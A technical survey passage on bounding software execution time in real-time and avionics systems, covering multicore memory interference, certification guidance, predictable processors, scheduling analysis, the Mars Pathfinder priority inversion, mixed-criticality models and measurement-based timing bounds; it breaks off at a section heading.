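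Suppose the test program sends one request to each of eight banks while other programs send eight requests of their own. If the other programs' requests are spread evenly across the banks, each of the test program's requests waits for at most one other. If they all go to one bank, the test program's request to that bank may wait for eight others, and the test program cannot continue until that request is served.

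The 88-fold slowdown came from programs that wrote to a single bank and moved less than 440 megabytes per second. Programs that read from all the banks moved the most data but caused the least slowdown. An engineer who tested a system by making the other cores move as much data as possible would have missed the worst case.

*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on Rockchip and NVIDIA chips. Many of the test programs ran slowest when the interfering program's data was about the size of the shared cache, and ran faster again when that data was larger.

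They also tested whether dividing the shared cache between programs prevents interference. On the Rockchip RK3568, an image-tracking program took up to 28% longer while another core read heavily from memory. Dividing the cache equally reduced this to 8–9%. When the other core was writing, the tracking program took up to 59% longer with the cache undivided and 63–68% longer with it divided equally. With only a quarter of the cache, it took up to 180% longer. The programs still shared main memory, and an interfering program with less cache starts using main memory sooner. On the larger RK3588, the tracking program never slowed by more than 10%.

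The 88-fold slowdown came from programs designed to cause it, and ordinary programs are unlikely to concentrate their accesses on one bank so consistently. But a hard guarantee has to cover everything the other cores may run, so the bound must account for such programs unless they are prevented from running.

Both teams also had to find out by experiment how parts of the hardware worked. Sullivan and colleagues inferred from access times which addresses belonged to the same bank, and had to estimate the Orin's memory timing. Pradhan and colleagues tested whether the Rockchip chips scramble the addresses that determine where data goes in the shared cache, because Arm's documentation does not cover this.

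*Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) treats a task's worst-case execution time as a function C(b, k), where b is the memory bandwidth and k the number of cache partitions available to its core. On a chip with timing anomalies, a delay of 10 cycles can lengthen the whole run by more than 10, so it may be unsafe to take the shortcut of bounding the time for the task running alone and adding a fixed delay for each memory access.

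### What aviation authorities require

Aviation authorities made recommendations on multicore chips in CAST-32A, a 2016 position paper. Formal guidance followed in Europe with EASA's AMC 20-193, *Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and in the United States with the FAA's AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for embedded computers, describes the two as substantially identical. Both set out an acceptable way to satisfy the regulations, but developers may propose another.

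The guidance applies to chips with at least two active cores if any of the software, or the hardware containing the chip, is in the top three of five safety levels. It defines an interference channel as "a platform property that may cause interference between software applications or tasks". Developers must identify the channels that could affect their software and verify that their countermeasures work. At the lowest of the three levels, they may sometimes skip this analysis, but must then test all the programs together. At the two higher levels, they must also verify that the software's total demand never exceeds what the chip can supply.

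Engineers may determine each program's worst-case execution time separately if they verify that the system keeps every program within its share of time and resources, whatever the other cores are doing. They may also do this for a single program if they show that interference with it is under control. Otherwise, they must determine the time by analysis and confirm it by tests on the actual chip, with all the software running in its final configuration. The FAA considers simulation less likely to be representative because the mechanisms that cause interference are proprietary.

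Engineers can list only the channels they know about, so this does not prove that no other channel exists. The guidance covers what to do if they discover more during the project. It also suggests a "safety net" outside the chip to detect and contain failures. *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) describes an aid, then still in development, for applying the guidance.

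The guidance assumes that each program stays on the core it was given at start-up. It does not cover operating systems that freely move programs between cores, although developers may be able to justify restricted movement, such as switching between configurations they have already approved. A computer has no final configuration to test if people can install any program on it, or if an AI agent can start new programs of its own choosing.

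### Changing the processor instead

In *The Case for the Precision Timed (PRET) Machine* (2007), Edwards and Lee proposed building processors whose timing is as easy to control as their logic. A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does but not how long it takes, so two chips can run the same program correctly and take different amounts of time. In *Time for High Confidence Software Systems*, Lee stresses that a timing result is "valid only for that exact hardware and software".

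This is expensive for aircraft makers. Edwards and Lee argue that a company planning to produce an aircraft model for 50 years needs a 50-year stock of identical parts, because even a slightly improved chip might change the timing and force the company to recertify the system.

Edwards and Lee's design replaces caches with scratchpads, which are small, fast memories whose contents the software controls, so access times are predictable. The pipeline takes instructions in turn from several threads, which are programs or parts of programs. Special instructions let the software measure and control time. Edwards and Lee acknowledge that precise timing is "easy to achieve if you are willing to forgo performance", and regard combining precise timing with performance as the real engineering challenge.

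In *Programming Time-Predictable Processors with Lingua Franca*, Mæhlum, Jellum and colleagues (2025) compared one such processor, FlexPRET, with three ordinary boards. Each board ran a control loop every 10 milliseconds while about 1,100 signals interrupted it during the test. On FlexPRET, the step that read the simulated sensor took exactly 47.280 microseconds every time except the first. On the RP2040, a small microcontroller, it took less than 100 microseconds without interruptions but up to 1,796 with them. On a Raspberry Pi running Linux, the longest time was 3,037 microseconds, almost 3,000 above the average, and Mæhlum and colleagues could not tell whether a longer one was possible.

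FlexPRET's predictable timing came with a loss of speed. The processor ran at 100 megahertz and gave the control loop a quarter of its cycles, so the loop effectively had a 25-megahertz processor. The Raspberry Pi's clock ran at 56 times that rate. Part of this gap exists because FlexPRET ran on a reprogrammable chip, which is usually slower than one manufactured for a single design.

FlexPRET performs better when it has several threads to run. It completed three identical computations side by side in about 2,570 microseconds, or 257,000 clock cycles. The nRF52, an ordinary microcontroller, took about 336,000 cycles to run them one after another. A job that splits into several threads may therefore lose little speed on a processor like FlexPRET, while one long sequence of steps loses much more.

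FlexPRET can also stop a computation when its time runs out, even if nobody has been able to bound how long it would take. Mæhlum and colleagues warn that stopping it can leave the program's data in an inconsistent state.

Several other designs aim for predictable timing. XMOS sells multicore chips based on similar principles, and the research processor Patmos uses caches designed for predictability. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) cites two more research processors, SIC and MINOTAuR. SIC's designers proved that its timing is predictable. MINOTAuR can still execute instructions before it is certain that they are needed.

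Much of the industry has nevertheless moved towards more complex chips. Wind River (2024), which sells operating systems for aircraft, says avionics companies are adopting multicore processors because they want more software functions, they need to save space, weight and power, and fast single-core chips are becoming hard to obtain. Chip makers mostly design for average speed. Some older Arm processors let software lock chosen data in the cache, which makes timing more predictable, but Pradhan and colleagues report that Arm later phased out this feature.

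Supporters of predictable hardware can reply that much of a fast chip's speed doesn't help meet a hard deadline. The first seL4 bounds were about six times the measured times, even for the same path through the code. If a predictable chip allowed an almost exact bound, it could run at about a sixth of the speed and still guarantee the same deadline.

Engineers can also add some protection to a conventional design. Sullivan and colleagues simulated a four-core chip with a regulator that limits how much data the other three cores can move to and from each memory bank. With a limit of 53 megabytes per second per bank, a test program on the protected core ran at most 13% slower than it did alone. The regulator added less than half a percent to the chip's area and lowered its maximum clock speed by 3%.

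The regulator mainly slowed the other three cores. With eight banks, their combined limit was about 424 megabytes per second, compared with more than 5 gigabytes per second without a limit. This was a large improvement on regulators that set one limit for the whole memory, under which ordinary programs ran 5.74 times slower on average. But the 13% is a measured slowdown and not an upper bound, because Sullivan and colleagues chose the limit by experiment.

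Whether a predictable chip is worth the lost speed depends largely on how much computing the critical task needs. A control loop with a few hundred microseconds of work every 10 milliseconds can run on a slow, predictable chip with time to spare. A program that has to interpret camera images many times a second may need a much faster chip, even if nobody can compute a useful bound for the program on that chip.

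## Proving that a whole set of tasks meets its deadlines

The bound C excludes the time a task waits while other tasks use the processor. To prove that every task still meets its deadline, engineers need each task's bound C, period T and deadline D, and the scheduler's rule for choosing which task to run.

### Fixed priorities and earliest deadlines

Two scheduling rules dominate the theory. Under fixed-priority scheduling, engineers give each task a permanent rank. The processor works on the highest-ranked task that is ready, interrupting a lower-ranked one if necessary. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, it works on whichever ready task has the nearest deadline, so the order changes as the system runs.

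Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, proved the basic results about both rules in 1973. They had in mind a single processor that controls some piece of equipment, such as an antenna tracking a spacecraft, and they made five assumptions:

- Every task with a hard deadline becomes ready at a constant interval, its period T.
- Each run must finish before the next one is due to start, so D equals T.
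- No task has to wait for another task to start or finish.
- Each run of a task takes the same time C, which can stand for the longest time and can include the cost of switching between tasks.
- Irregular work, such as recovery from a failure, has no hard deadline.

Each task uses a share C/T of the processor, and the sum of these shares is the utilisation U. If U is above 1, the tasks need more processor time than there is, so no scheduling rule can meet every deadline. Liu and Layland proved that earliest-deadline-first scheduling meets every deadline whenever U is at most 1.

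The proof starts with a missed deadline and the longest stretch before it, of length t, in which the processor worked only on runs that became ready and fell due within that stretch. Each task can have at most t/T such runs, each taking C, so all the tasks together need at most U × t of processor time. But the processor was busy throughout and still had work left at the deadline, so the tasks needed more than t, which is possible only if U is above 1.

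Fixed priorities cannot always use the whole processor. Liu and Layland showed that the best fixed order gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods, in the sense that if any fixed order meets all the deadlines, this one does too. With n tasks in this order, every deadline holds if

U ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1).

The limit is 0.828 for two tasks and 0.780 for three, and it falls towards 0.693 as the number of tasks grows.

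An example with two tasks shows where the lost capacity goes. Suppose one task needs 41 milliseconds out of every 100, and the other needs 59 out of every 141. If both become ready at time 0, the first runs until 41 and the second runs until 100, when the first becomes ready again and runs until 141. The second task has finished by then, but if it had needed one more millisecond, it would have missed its deadline at 141. The processor is idle for about a sixth of the time in the long run, yet neither task can run any longer without causing a missed deadline. Under earliest-deadline-first, the second task could take 83 milliseconds.

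Fixed priorities still have practical advantages. Liu and Layland noted that the interrupt hardware of their day already behaved like a fixed-priority scheduler. It is also easier to tell which tasks can be delayed when one runs too long, because only the tasks ranked below it are at risk, whereas under earliest-deadline-first any task could be delayed.

Liu and Layland wrote that, of their five assumptions, constant periods and constant running times were perhaps "the most important and least defensible". They recommended that designers build hard real-time tasks to fit these two.

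### Calculating the longest response time

The utilisation limit is safe but crude. For example, three tasks that take 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds, with periods of 4, 6 and 12 milliseconds, have a utilisation of 0.833. This is above the limit of 0.780 for three tasks, so the test does not show whether they will meet their deadlines.

*Finding Response Times in a Real-Time System* (Joseph and Pandya, 1986) gives a more precise method, which computes each task's longest response time and compares it with the task's deadline. The method builds on another of Liu and Layland's results, that a task's response time is longest when it becomes ready at the same moment as every task ranked above it. If one of those tasks started a little later, it could only take up less of the waiting task's time.

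Suppose the task in question finishes after a time R. By then, a higher-ranked task j with period Tⱼ has become ready ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Each of those runs takes Cⱼ. The processor has had to do all of this work as well as the task's own, so

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ,

where the sum covers all higher-ranked tasks. R appears on both sides, so engineers start with R = C, work out the right-hand side, put the answer back in, and repeat until it stops changing or passes the deadline. For the third task in the example, the calculation goes as follows:

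| Trial value of R (ms) | Runs of first task | Runs of second task | Total work (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |

The third task finishes within 10 milliseconds, 2 milliseconds before its deadline. The same calculation gives 1 millisecond for the first task and 3 for the second, so all three tasks meet their deadlines.

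Suppose the bound for the first task is wrong, and the task actually takes 2 milliseconds. The trial values for the third task become 3, 7, 11 and then 13, which is past its deadline of 12. The first two tasks still finish on time, after 2 and 4 milliseconds. The third task's own bound is correct, so an engineer who examined only that task would not find the error. The third task would still meet its deadline if the first took no more than about 1.66 milliseconds.

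A task that finishes early does no harm here, because lowering any C or lengthening any T can only make the right-hand side of the equation smaller. Burns and Davis (2022), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, a review of scheduling research, call an analysis sustainable if a set of tasks that passes it still passes after such improvements. Without this property, a bound on running time would be much less useful, because tasks usually finish well before their bounds. This simple scheduling model has no counterpart to the timing anomalies inside a processor, where a faster step can lengthen the whole run, though those anomalies can make C itself wrong.

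### How an unimportant task stopped a spacecraft's computer

Tasks that share data have to wait for one another. If one task reads a table while another is halfway through changing it, the reader may get nonsense. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one task can hold at a time. The code a task runs while holding the lock is called a critical section. A high-priority task may therefore have to wait for a low-priority one to release a lock, which engineers call priority inversion.

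The best-known case happened on Mars in 1997. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is a first-hand account by the leader of the software team for NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander. The lander's computer exchanged data with its instruments in 125-millisecond cycles. In each cycle, a high-priority task distributed the incoming data. A task with even higher priority then prepared the next cycle and checked that the distribution had finished.

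A low-priority task that handled weather data took a lock, and several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock. The distribution task then needed the same lock and had to wait. The medium-priority tasks did not need the lock, but they had higher priority than the weather task and kept running, so the weather task could not release it. When the next cycle was due, the checking task found that the distribution task had missed a hard deadline, and the spacecraft reset its computer. The data already collected survived, but the rest of that day's activities had to wait until the next day.

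Reeves's team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it, and gave priority to the landing software. They had tested the system at the highest data rates they expected, but the rates on Mars were higher. After the resets, they ran the same activities repeatedly in a laboratory and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, with the help of a logging tool they had built into the software.

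The lock was inside a service of Wind River's operating system, which the team had bought. The team had protected other locks in the flight software against priority inversion, but had not realised that this one needed protection. Wind River had left the protection off by default to make the service faster. Turning it on affected every lock of that kind on the spacecraft, so the team analysed and tested the change before sending it to Mars.

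The protection, priority inheritance, was already several years old. *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) describes a rule under which a task that holds up a more important one temporarily takes on that task's priority. Under this rule, Pathfinder's weather task would have run at the distribution task's priority until it released the lock, so the medium-priority tasks could not have interrupted it.

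Priority inheritance limits the delay but leaves two problems. A task that needs several locks may have to wait for a different low-priority task to release each one. Two tasks can also deadlock, which means that each holds a lock the other needs and both wait forever. Sha and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter rule, the priority ceiling protocol. Each lock has a ceiling, which is the highest priority of any task that may ever use it. A task may take a new lock only if its own priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks currently hold.

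This rule makes deadlock impossible. A task that does not pause partway through, for example to wait for a device, waits for at most one critical section of one lower-priority task. The rule sometimes makes a task wait for a lock that is free. It also requires engineers to know in advance which tasks may use which locks.

Even a published proof can contain a mistake. Sha and colleagues specified that a task leaving a critical section returns to the priority it had on entering it. Suppose a low-priority task takes lock 1 and then lock 2, and a high-priority task then starts waiting for lock 1. The low-priority task inherits the high priority, but returns to low priority when it releases lock 2, even though the high-priority task is still waiting for lock 1. Medium-priority tasks can then interrupt the low-priority task again, as on Pathfinder. Computer scientists have since corrected the rule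 and proved the new version with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

With a working protocol, engineers can add the longest such wait, B, to the response-time equation:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ.

Suppose the first and third tasks in the three-task example share a lock, and the third can hold it for 2 milliseconds. The second task never uses the lock, but it too may have to wait while the third runs at the first task's priority. The second task's longest response time rises from 3 milliseconds to 6, which is exactly its deadline, so it could be late if the third task held the lock any longer.

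### Confining an overrun to its own slot

All these proofs fail if a task runs longer than its bound. Engineers can guard against this by having the operating system enforce the bound as a budget. In the three-task example, it would stop the first task after 1 millisecond even if the task needed 2. The first task might then fail to produce its result, but the third would still finish within 10 milliseconds.

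ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, applies this idea to whole programs. It divides the processor's time into windows that repeat in a fixed order and gives each window to one partition, which contains one or more tasks. For example, a schedule might repeat every 10 milliseconds, with 5 for flight control, 3 for displays and 2 for maintenance. If a maintenance task enters an endless loop, it wastes the 2 milliseconds assigned to maintenance in each cycle, but flight control and displays still get their full time.

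This protection can delay tasks. If a display task needs 3 milliseconds and becomes ready just as its window closes, it waits 7 milliseconds for the next window and finishes 10 milliseconds after it became ready. In a strict version, other partitions also can't use the time that one partition leaves unused.

*Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) describes a more flexible arrangement in aircraft systems from Honeywell. Each task has an enforced budget, but the tasks run in priority order, and when one finishes early, the others can use the rest of its budget. Vestal says engineers often count on this leftover time when they decide whether less critical tasks will meet their deadlines.

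### Several bounds for one task

Vestal wanted to make that reasoning rigorous. Aviation rules rank software by the harm an error could do, from level A, where it might cause the loss of the aircraft, to level D, where it might at worst cause inconvenience. Vestal conjectured that the more confidence engineers need in a bound, the larger it becomes. They might use the longest time seen in ordinary tests for the least critical tasks, and a bound from more thorough analysis for the most critical ones. Conventional scheduling analysis uses a single, cautious bound for each task, even when checking whether a level D task will meet its deadline.

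In Vestal's model, each task instead has a bound for each level. To check a task, engineers fill in the response-time equation using every task's bound at the level of the task being checked. In Vestal's example, a level B task has a period of 2 milliseconds and a bound of 1 millisecond at level B confidence but 2 milliseconds at level A. A level A task has a period of 4 milliseconds and a bound of 1 millisecond at both levels.

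With only the cautious bounds, the utilisation is 1.25, and the tasks would fail the test under any scheduler. Under Vestal's rule, the level A task can run first and finish within 1 millisecond whatever the other task does. The level B task then finishes within 2 milliseconds, according to the level B bounds. It may be late if it needs 2 milliseconds of processor time, but the evidence that it won't is as strong as its level requires. The usual order, which gives priority to the task with the shorter period, would fail here because the level B task could take the whole processor according to its level A bound.

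Vestal tried the model on data from three Honeywell avionics systems, computing the largest factor by which every execution time could grow before a task failed the test. For the three-task example, that factor is 1.2. Conventional analysis gave 1.08, 1.24 and 1.07 for the three systems, and using several bounds raised these to 1.20, 1.26 and 1.09. The second and third rose to 1.76 and 1.70 when Vestal also divided critical tasks into short slices, so that they could take priority without holding up other tasks for long.

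The data give only weak support for the conjecture. Honeywell had not recorded several bounds for each task, so Vestal constructed them from two figures, the longest measured time and the enforced budget. In the one system for which Vestal lists every task, the budgets of level A tasks were 15–19% above the measured times. Some level C and D budgets were about 50% above, and others were hardly above. These figures do not show margins growing with the level, although engineers test level A tasks more thoroughly, so the measured times for those tasks may already be closer to the worst case. Vestal called the results suggestive but not conclusive.

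Many researchers took up the idea, and Burns and Davis (2026) extended their review to work published by the end of 2025. In a common version of the model, the system starts in a normal mode, in which every task meets its deadline. If a task runs past its smaller bound, the system switches to a second mode, drops the less critical tasks and guarantees only the critical ones. The analysis must also cover the switch, because a system can meet all its deadlines in each mode and still miss one while changing between them.

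Engineers objected to dropping tasks that are still critical to some degree, and to models that never bring them back. Burns and Davis reply that the switch should never happen in a well-built system, so it matters only for the proof, but they accept that it may happen in less critical systems, such as some in cars. For those, researchers have proposed running the less critical tasks less often, shortening them, moving them to another processor, or dropping them in order of importance. Another method lets the system return to normal after other tasks have made up for the overrun by finishing sooner than expected or not running.

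A deeper objection is that criticality, as safety standards define it, does not measure importance. Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, compared the academic models with the standards and found common misconceptions. Burns and Davis give an example from the car industry's standard, ISO 26262. A function whose failure would be severe may get a low level because failure is very unlikely, but dropping the function in an emergency makes that failure certain. The standard also lets designers build one highly critical function from several different components of lower criticality that back each other up, and dropping one would remove the backup. Some researchers therefore use a separate importance rating for each task to decide what to drop, and use criticality only to choose the bounds.

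On a processor with predictable behaviour, a task has one true WCET, and the different bounds reflect only what engineers know about it. Burns and Davis say it would "certainly be hard to estimate" how much confidence would increase if every bound rose by 10%. They add that research had yet to reconcile flexible scheduling, which needs to move time between tasks as the system runs, with certified systems, which require complete separation or fixed partitions.

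### When timing results survive integration

A timing result is composable if engineers can establish it for one part of a system and still rely on it after adding the other parts. This saves a lot of work, because different companies often write the parts and each part may change many times.

How composable the results are depends partly on the scheduler. Under earliest-deadline-first and Liu and Layland's assumptions, adding a task requires knowing only its share C/T, and all deadlines hold as long as the total is at most 1. Under fixed priorities, the new task's priority also matters. Suppose a fourth task, which takes 2 milliseconds out of every 12, joins the three in the example. At the lowest priority, it finishes within 12 milliseconds and leaves the others' longest response times at 1, 3 and 10. At the highest priority, it finishes within 2, but the others' times rise to 3, 6 and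 12. All the deadlines still hold, but checking this requires redoing the calculation for every task. With fixed partitions, the calculation for one partition depends only on its own tasks and windows.

All of this assumes that C stays the same when other tasks are present, but shared hardware can change it. On one core, a task that interrupts another can push its data out of the cache, so the interrupted task takes longer. Engineers have to allow for the time it takes to reload the data or make the cache's starting state predictable, as Honeywell's engineers sometimes did by emptying the cache at each switch. Programs on separate cores still slow one another through shared memory, and time windows on one core don't prevent this. Shared locks also spread delays from one part of the system to another unless a protocol limits them. In 2022, Burns and Davis still listed composable timing across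 levels of criticality as an open problem.

Burns and Davis require the system to limit both how long each run lasts and how often a task becomes ready, because a task that becomes ready more often than its period allows can take as much processor time as one that runs too long. A program that can start new tasks at any time needs a budget that covers all of them together.

Vestal asked how engineers could have a highly reliable time bound for software that is not itself highly reliable, since it might contain an endless loop. In practice, they enforce a time budget. The same method would let a program with no usable bound, such as an AI planner or an agent with learned components, share a processor with hard real-time tasks. Whether those tasks met their deadlines would then depend on the budget and the mechanism that enforces it, provided the program could not delay them through locks or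 shared hardware. The program itself would have no guarantee of finishing within its budget.

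## Measured bounds, probabilistic bounds and what aviation certifiers accept

Scheduling analysis takes each task's execution-time bound C as given. Static analysis can supply a sound C, but many engineers get theirs by timing the program on real hardware, and those tests may miss the slowest possible run. Aviation authorities do not rule out measurement. They approve software on a large body of evidence, including timing evidence, and let the developer choose and defend a method for bounding execution time.

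### Levels, objectives and traceability

The main guidance for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. Developers may propose another way, but those who choose DO-178C must satisfy every objective for their software's level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

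A separate safety assessment sets the level, according to the worst effect that a software error could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
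| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is something that must be true, for example that the software's requirements comply with those of the whole system. DO-178C also suggests activities for meeting each objective, but developers may substitute others if the authority agrees. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed DO-178C's implicit argument that software meeting these objectives should be safe enough. In many places they found no stated reason why a group of objectives is sufficient. Experience is part of the case for the objectives. According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, the committee that wrote DO-178C kept the basic principles of the 1992 version because they had proved useful in practice.

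Developers must be able to trace each system requirement to the software requirements that implement it, then to the code and the tests, and back again. If the flaps must stop within 50 milliseconds of a fault, for example, tracing forwards shows whether any code does this and any test checks it. Tracing backwards from the code can reveal a function that no requirement calls for, which developers normally have to remove. Designers also add requirements, such as a limit on the size of a number, and must give these to the safety assessors with the reason for each.

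Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran, which they call structural coverage. Code that never ran may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody needs. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A and (B or C)", four tests can do this:

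| A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True |
| False | True | False | False |
| True | False | False | False |
| True | False | True | True |

The top two rows differ only in A, and the bottom two only in C. The first and third rows differ only in B.

Tests that achieve full coverage at level A can still miss the longest running time. Suppose a program makes two simple choices in a row, and each leads to either a fast branch of 10 microseconds or a slow one of 50. One test takes the slow branch and then the fast one, and another does the reverse. Together they exercise every statement, decision and condition, and each takes 60 microseconds. Neither test takes both slow branches, which would need 100 microseconds.

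### Timing evidence by a method of the developer's choice

DO-178C covers worst-case execution time and stack use under its objective on the accuracy and consistency of source code, which applies at levels A to C. That placement is outdated. Pothon says that reviewing source code for timing might have been acceptable when programmers made heavy use of assembly language, in which each line corresponds closely to a machine instruction. It no longer works, because the compiler and processor affect execution time too much.

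Some committee members wanted to move timing and stack use from source code review to testing, since engineers often have to run the program to learn anything about either. The committee made smaller changes instead. Developers now have to assess how the compiler, the linker (which joins the compiled parts into one program) and the hardware affect the worst-case execution time. The text acknowledges that tests may be needed in addition to reviews and analysis.

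A companion document, DO-248C, includes the question of whether timing measurements are enough or developers must rigorously demonstrate the worst case. Pothon finds that the revised answer lists the difficulties but adds no real information. According to Rapita Systems, which sells timing tools, the answer favours restricting the hardware and software to make execution times more predictable. Developers must also report their timing margins, including the worst-case execution time, in a final summary for the authority, and Rapita Systems recommends that they justify their choice of method there.

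A developer can therefore offer a static bound, a measured time with a margin, or a combination, and the authority judges whether the evidence is good enough. The guidance on multicore chips is more specific about what to test. The choice has commercial consequences, and AbsInt, which sells the static analyser aiT, quotes DO-178C's warning that testing "in general, cannot show the absence of errors".

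### Qualifying the tools

If developers rely on a tool instead of checking its output, they have to show that the tool can be trusted. DO-330, published with DO-178C, sets out how to qualify a tool at one of five levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on how much harm a fault in the tool could do.

A code generator can put an error into the flight software. If nobody checks its output and the software is level A, the generator needs TQL-1. A tool that only checks the software can at worst miss an error, so it normally needs TQL-5. If developers use the tool's result to justify skipping another check, the tool needs TQL-4 for level A or B software. Pothon explains that the checks act as a series of filters, so the tool's reliability has to make up for the one removed.

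A timing analyser is usually a checking tool. At TQL-5, its users must show that it meets their requirements in normal operation, but need not examine how it was designed. A sound bound for level A software may therefore come from a tool qualified mainly by testing. This testing is still useful because the maker can compare the tool's processor model with very large numbers of recorded runs once, instead of each aircraft project doing so under a deadline, though such comparisons cannot prove the model correct.

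### Approval of a fixed configuration

The evidence covers one version of the software, built with particular tools for particular hardware. According to Holloway and Graydon, developers of software at every level from A to D must label each version, record problems and changes, ensure that only authorised versions reach the aircraft, and keep enough to rebuild any past version exactly. These controls also cover the compiler, since two versions of it may produce slightly different machine code from the same source.

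When developers change approved software, the FAA expects them to analyse what the change affects and repeat the verification that the analysis shows is necessary. A change can affect timing well beyond the edited lines. If a new function moves an old one to a different place in memory, the old function may compete with other code for cache space and take longer, even though its own code is unchanged.

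DO-178C allows some changes without a new review. Before the first approval, developers can agree with the authority on limits within which users may later modify part of the software. They can also verify a table of settings separately from the program that reads it, provided they have shown that the program handles every permitted value. If developers retrained an AI agent every month, they would need a new approval each time, unless somebody could define the permitted changes in advance and show that the evidence holds for all of them.

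DO-178C remains in force. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) lists DO-395, a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software, as still in preparation in June 2026, with a revised FAA circular to follow.

### The longest time seen, plus a margin

The simplest way to get C from measurements is to run the task many times, take the longest time and add a margin. If the longest run took 100 microseconds, a team might set C to 120. The margin is meant to cover whatever the tests missed, but its size isn't derived from the program. A 20% margin may be more than enough for a task with one path but far too small for a task with a rare slow branch. No ordinary margin would have covered the 88-fold slowdown that other cores caused on a Raspberry Pi.

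Gustafsson and Ermedahl's *Experiences from Applying WCET Analysis in Industrial Settings* compares this practice with static analysis. It summarises five projects in which master's students spent about five months each on industrial code. One project was at Volvo CE, which makes construction vehicles. Its engineers had set the time limits for the software in a type of dump truck by using a timer in the operating system and adding a margin.

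The students first tried aiT on 24 tasks with almost no preparation. It produced bounds for 17, on average 59% lower than the engineers' figures. The students then studied 13 tasks more closely. They supplied limits for 12 loops by hand and added 183 notes to exclude impossible paths, which lowered the bounds by 5–31%. For 12 of the 13 tasks, the engineers' figure was at least 38% above the best static bound.

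For the remaining task, the engineers' figure was below the static bound. It was also below the time the students measured when they forced an emulator, a device that imitates the processor, to follow the path that aiT had identified as the slowest. Gustafsson and Ermedahl could not tell whether the figure was unsafe, because that path might be impossible in real use. The method had wasted processor time on 12 tasks and may have allowed too little on the thirteenth, and nothing in the measurements distinguished the two cases.

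Another project, on welding equipment, used an oscilloscope and a logic analyser, which records the memory addresses that the processor uses. The gaps between static bounds and measured times varied widely:

| Code | Instrument | Static bound above measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Welding code with few paths | Oscilloscope | 4–8% |
| More complex welding code | Oscilloscope | 19–117% |
| Welding code, same path for both methods | Logic analyser | 3–8% |
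| Volvo tasks, path chosen by aiT | Emulator | 4–33% |

A gap of 117% could mean that the bound was loose, that the measurements missed a slow path, or both. The students did not fully know which path the processor had taken. When they made both methods follow the same path, the gap was at most 8%, which suggests that differences between paths accounted for much of the larger gap. The processors were also fairly simple, and on faster chips, such as the one that runs seL4, static bounds can be several times the measured times even on the same path.

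The measurements were difficult. The students altered the program to try to trigger its slowest path, but the altered program sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and they could not be sure that the original could take that path. Interrupts sometimes stopped the code they were timing and inflated the result. Some routines took longer during start-up than in normal operation, so an engineer who began measuring after start-up would have missed their longest runs.

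Static analysis was also difficult, because the students had to understand the code in detail to supply the loop limits. Gustafsson and Ermedahl recommend using the methods together. An engineer can find the path that might be slowest with static analysis, work out whether any input can trigger it, and then time it on the real machine.

### Adding up measured fragments

Hybrid methods can account for a slow combination that no test ran. A hybrid tool records how long each short fragment of code takes during testing and keeps the longest time for each. It then uses a map of the program to find the path with the highest total. In the example with two choices, each test took 60 microseconds, but together the tests covered both slow branches, which took 50 microseconds each. The tool would add these and report 100 microseconds.

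*Tool Support for Verification of Software Timing and Stack Usage* (Kamei, Carta and colleagues, 2012) describes a research project at the aircraft maker Embraer that used tools from Rapita Systems to obtain worst-case figures for the time and stack use of a level A flight control system. Level A tests suit this approach because they have to run every statement, which gives the tool at least one measured time for each fragment.

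One measured time per branch may not be enough, because a branch's time can depend on what ran before it. Suppose the second slow branch takes 50 microseconds after the first fast branch, but 70 after the first slow branch, which pushes some of the second branch's data out of the cache. The longest run then takes 120 microseconds, although the tool reports 100. To find the missing 20, engineers would have to test both slow branches together, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. The total can also be too high, for example when no run takes both slow branches because one runs only when the aircraft climbs and the other only when it descends.

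Hybrid tools do not need a model of the processor, so they can handle chips whose makers publish too little for static analysis. But the result depends on whether the tests put each fragment in its slowest state, which engineers usually cannot confirm. Hybrid estimates are often better than a high-water mark with a margin, but they are not sound bounds.

### A probability for every time budget

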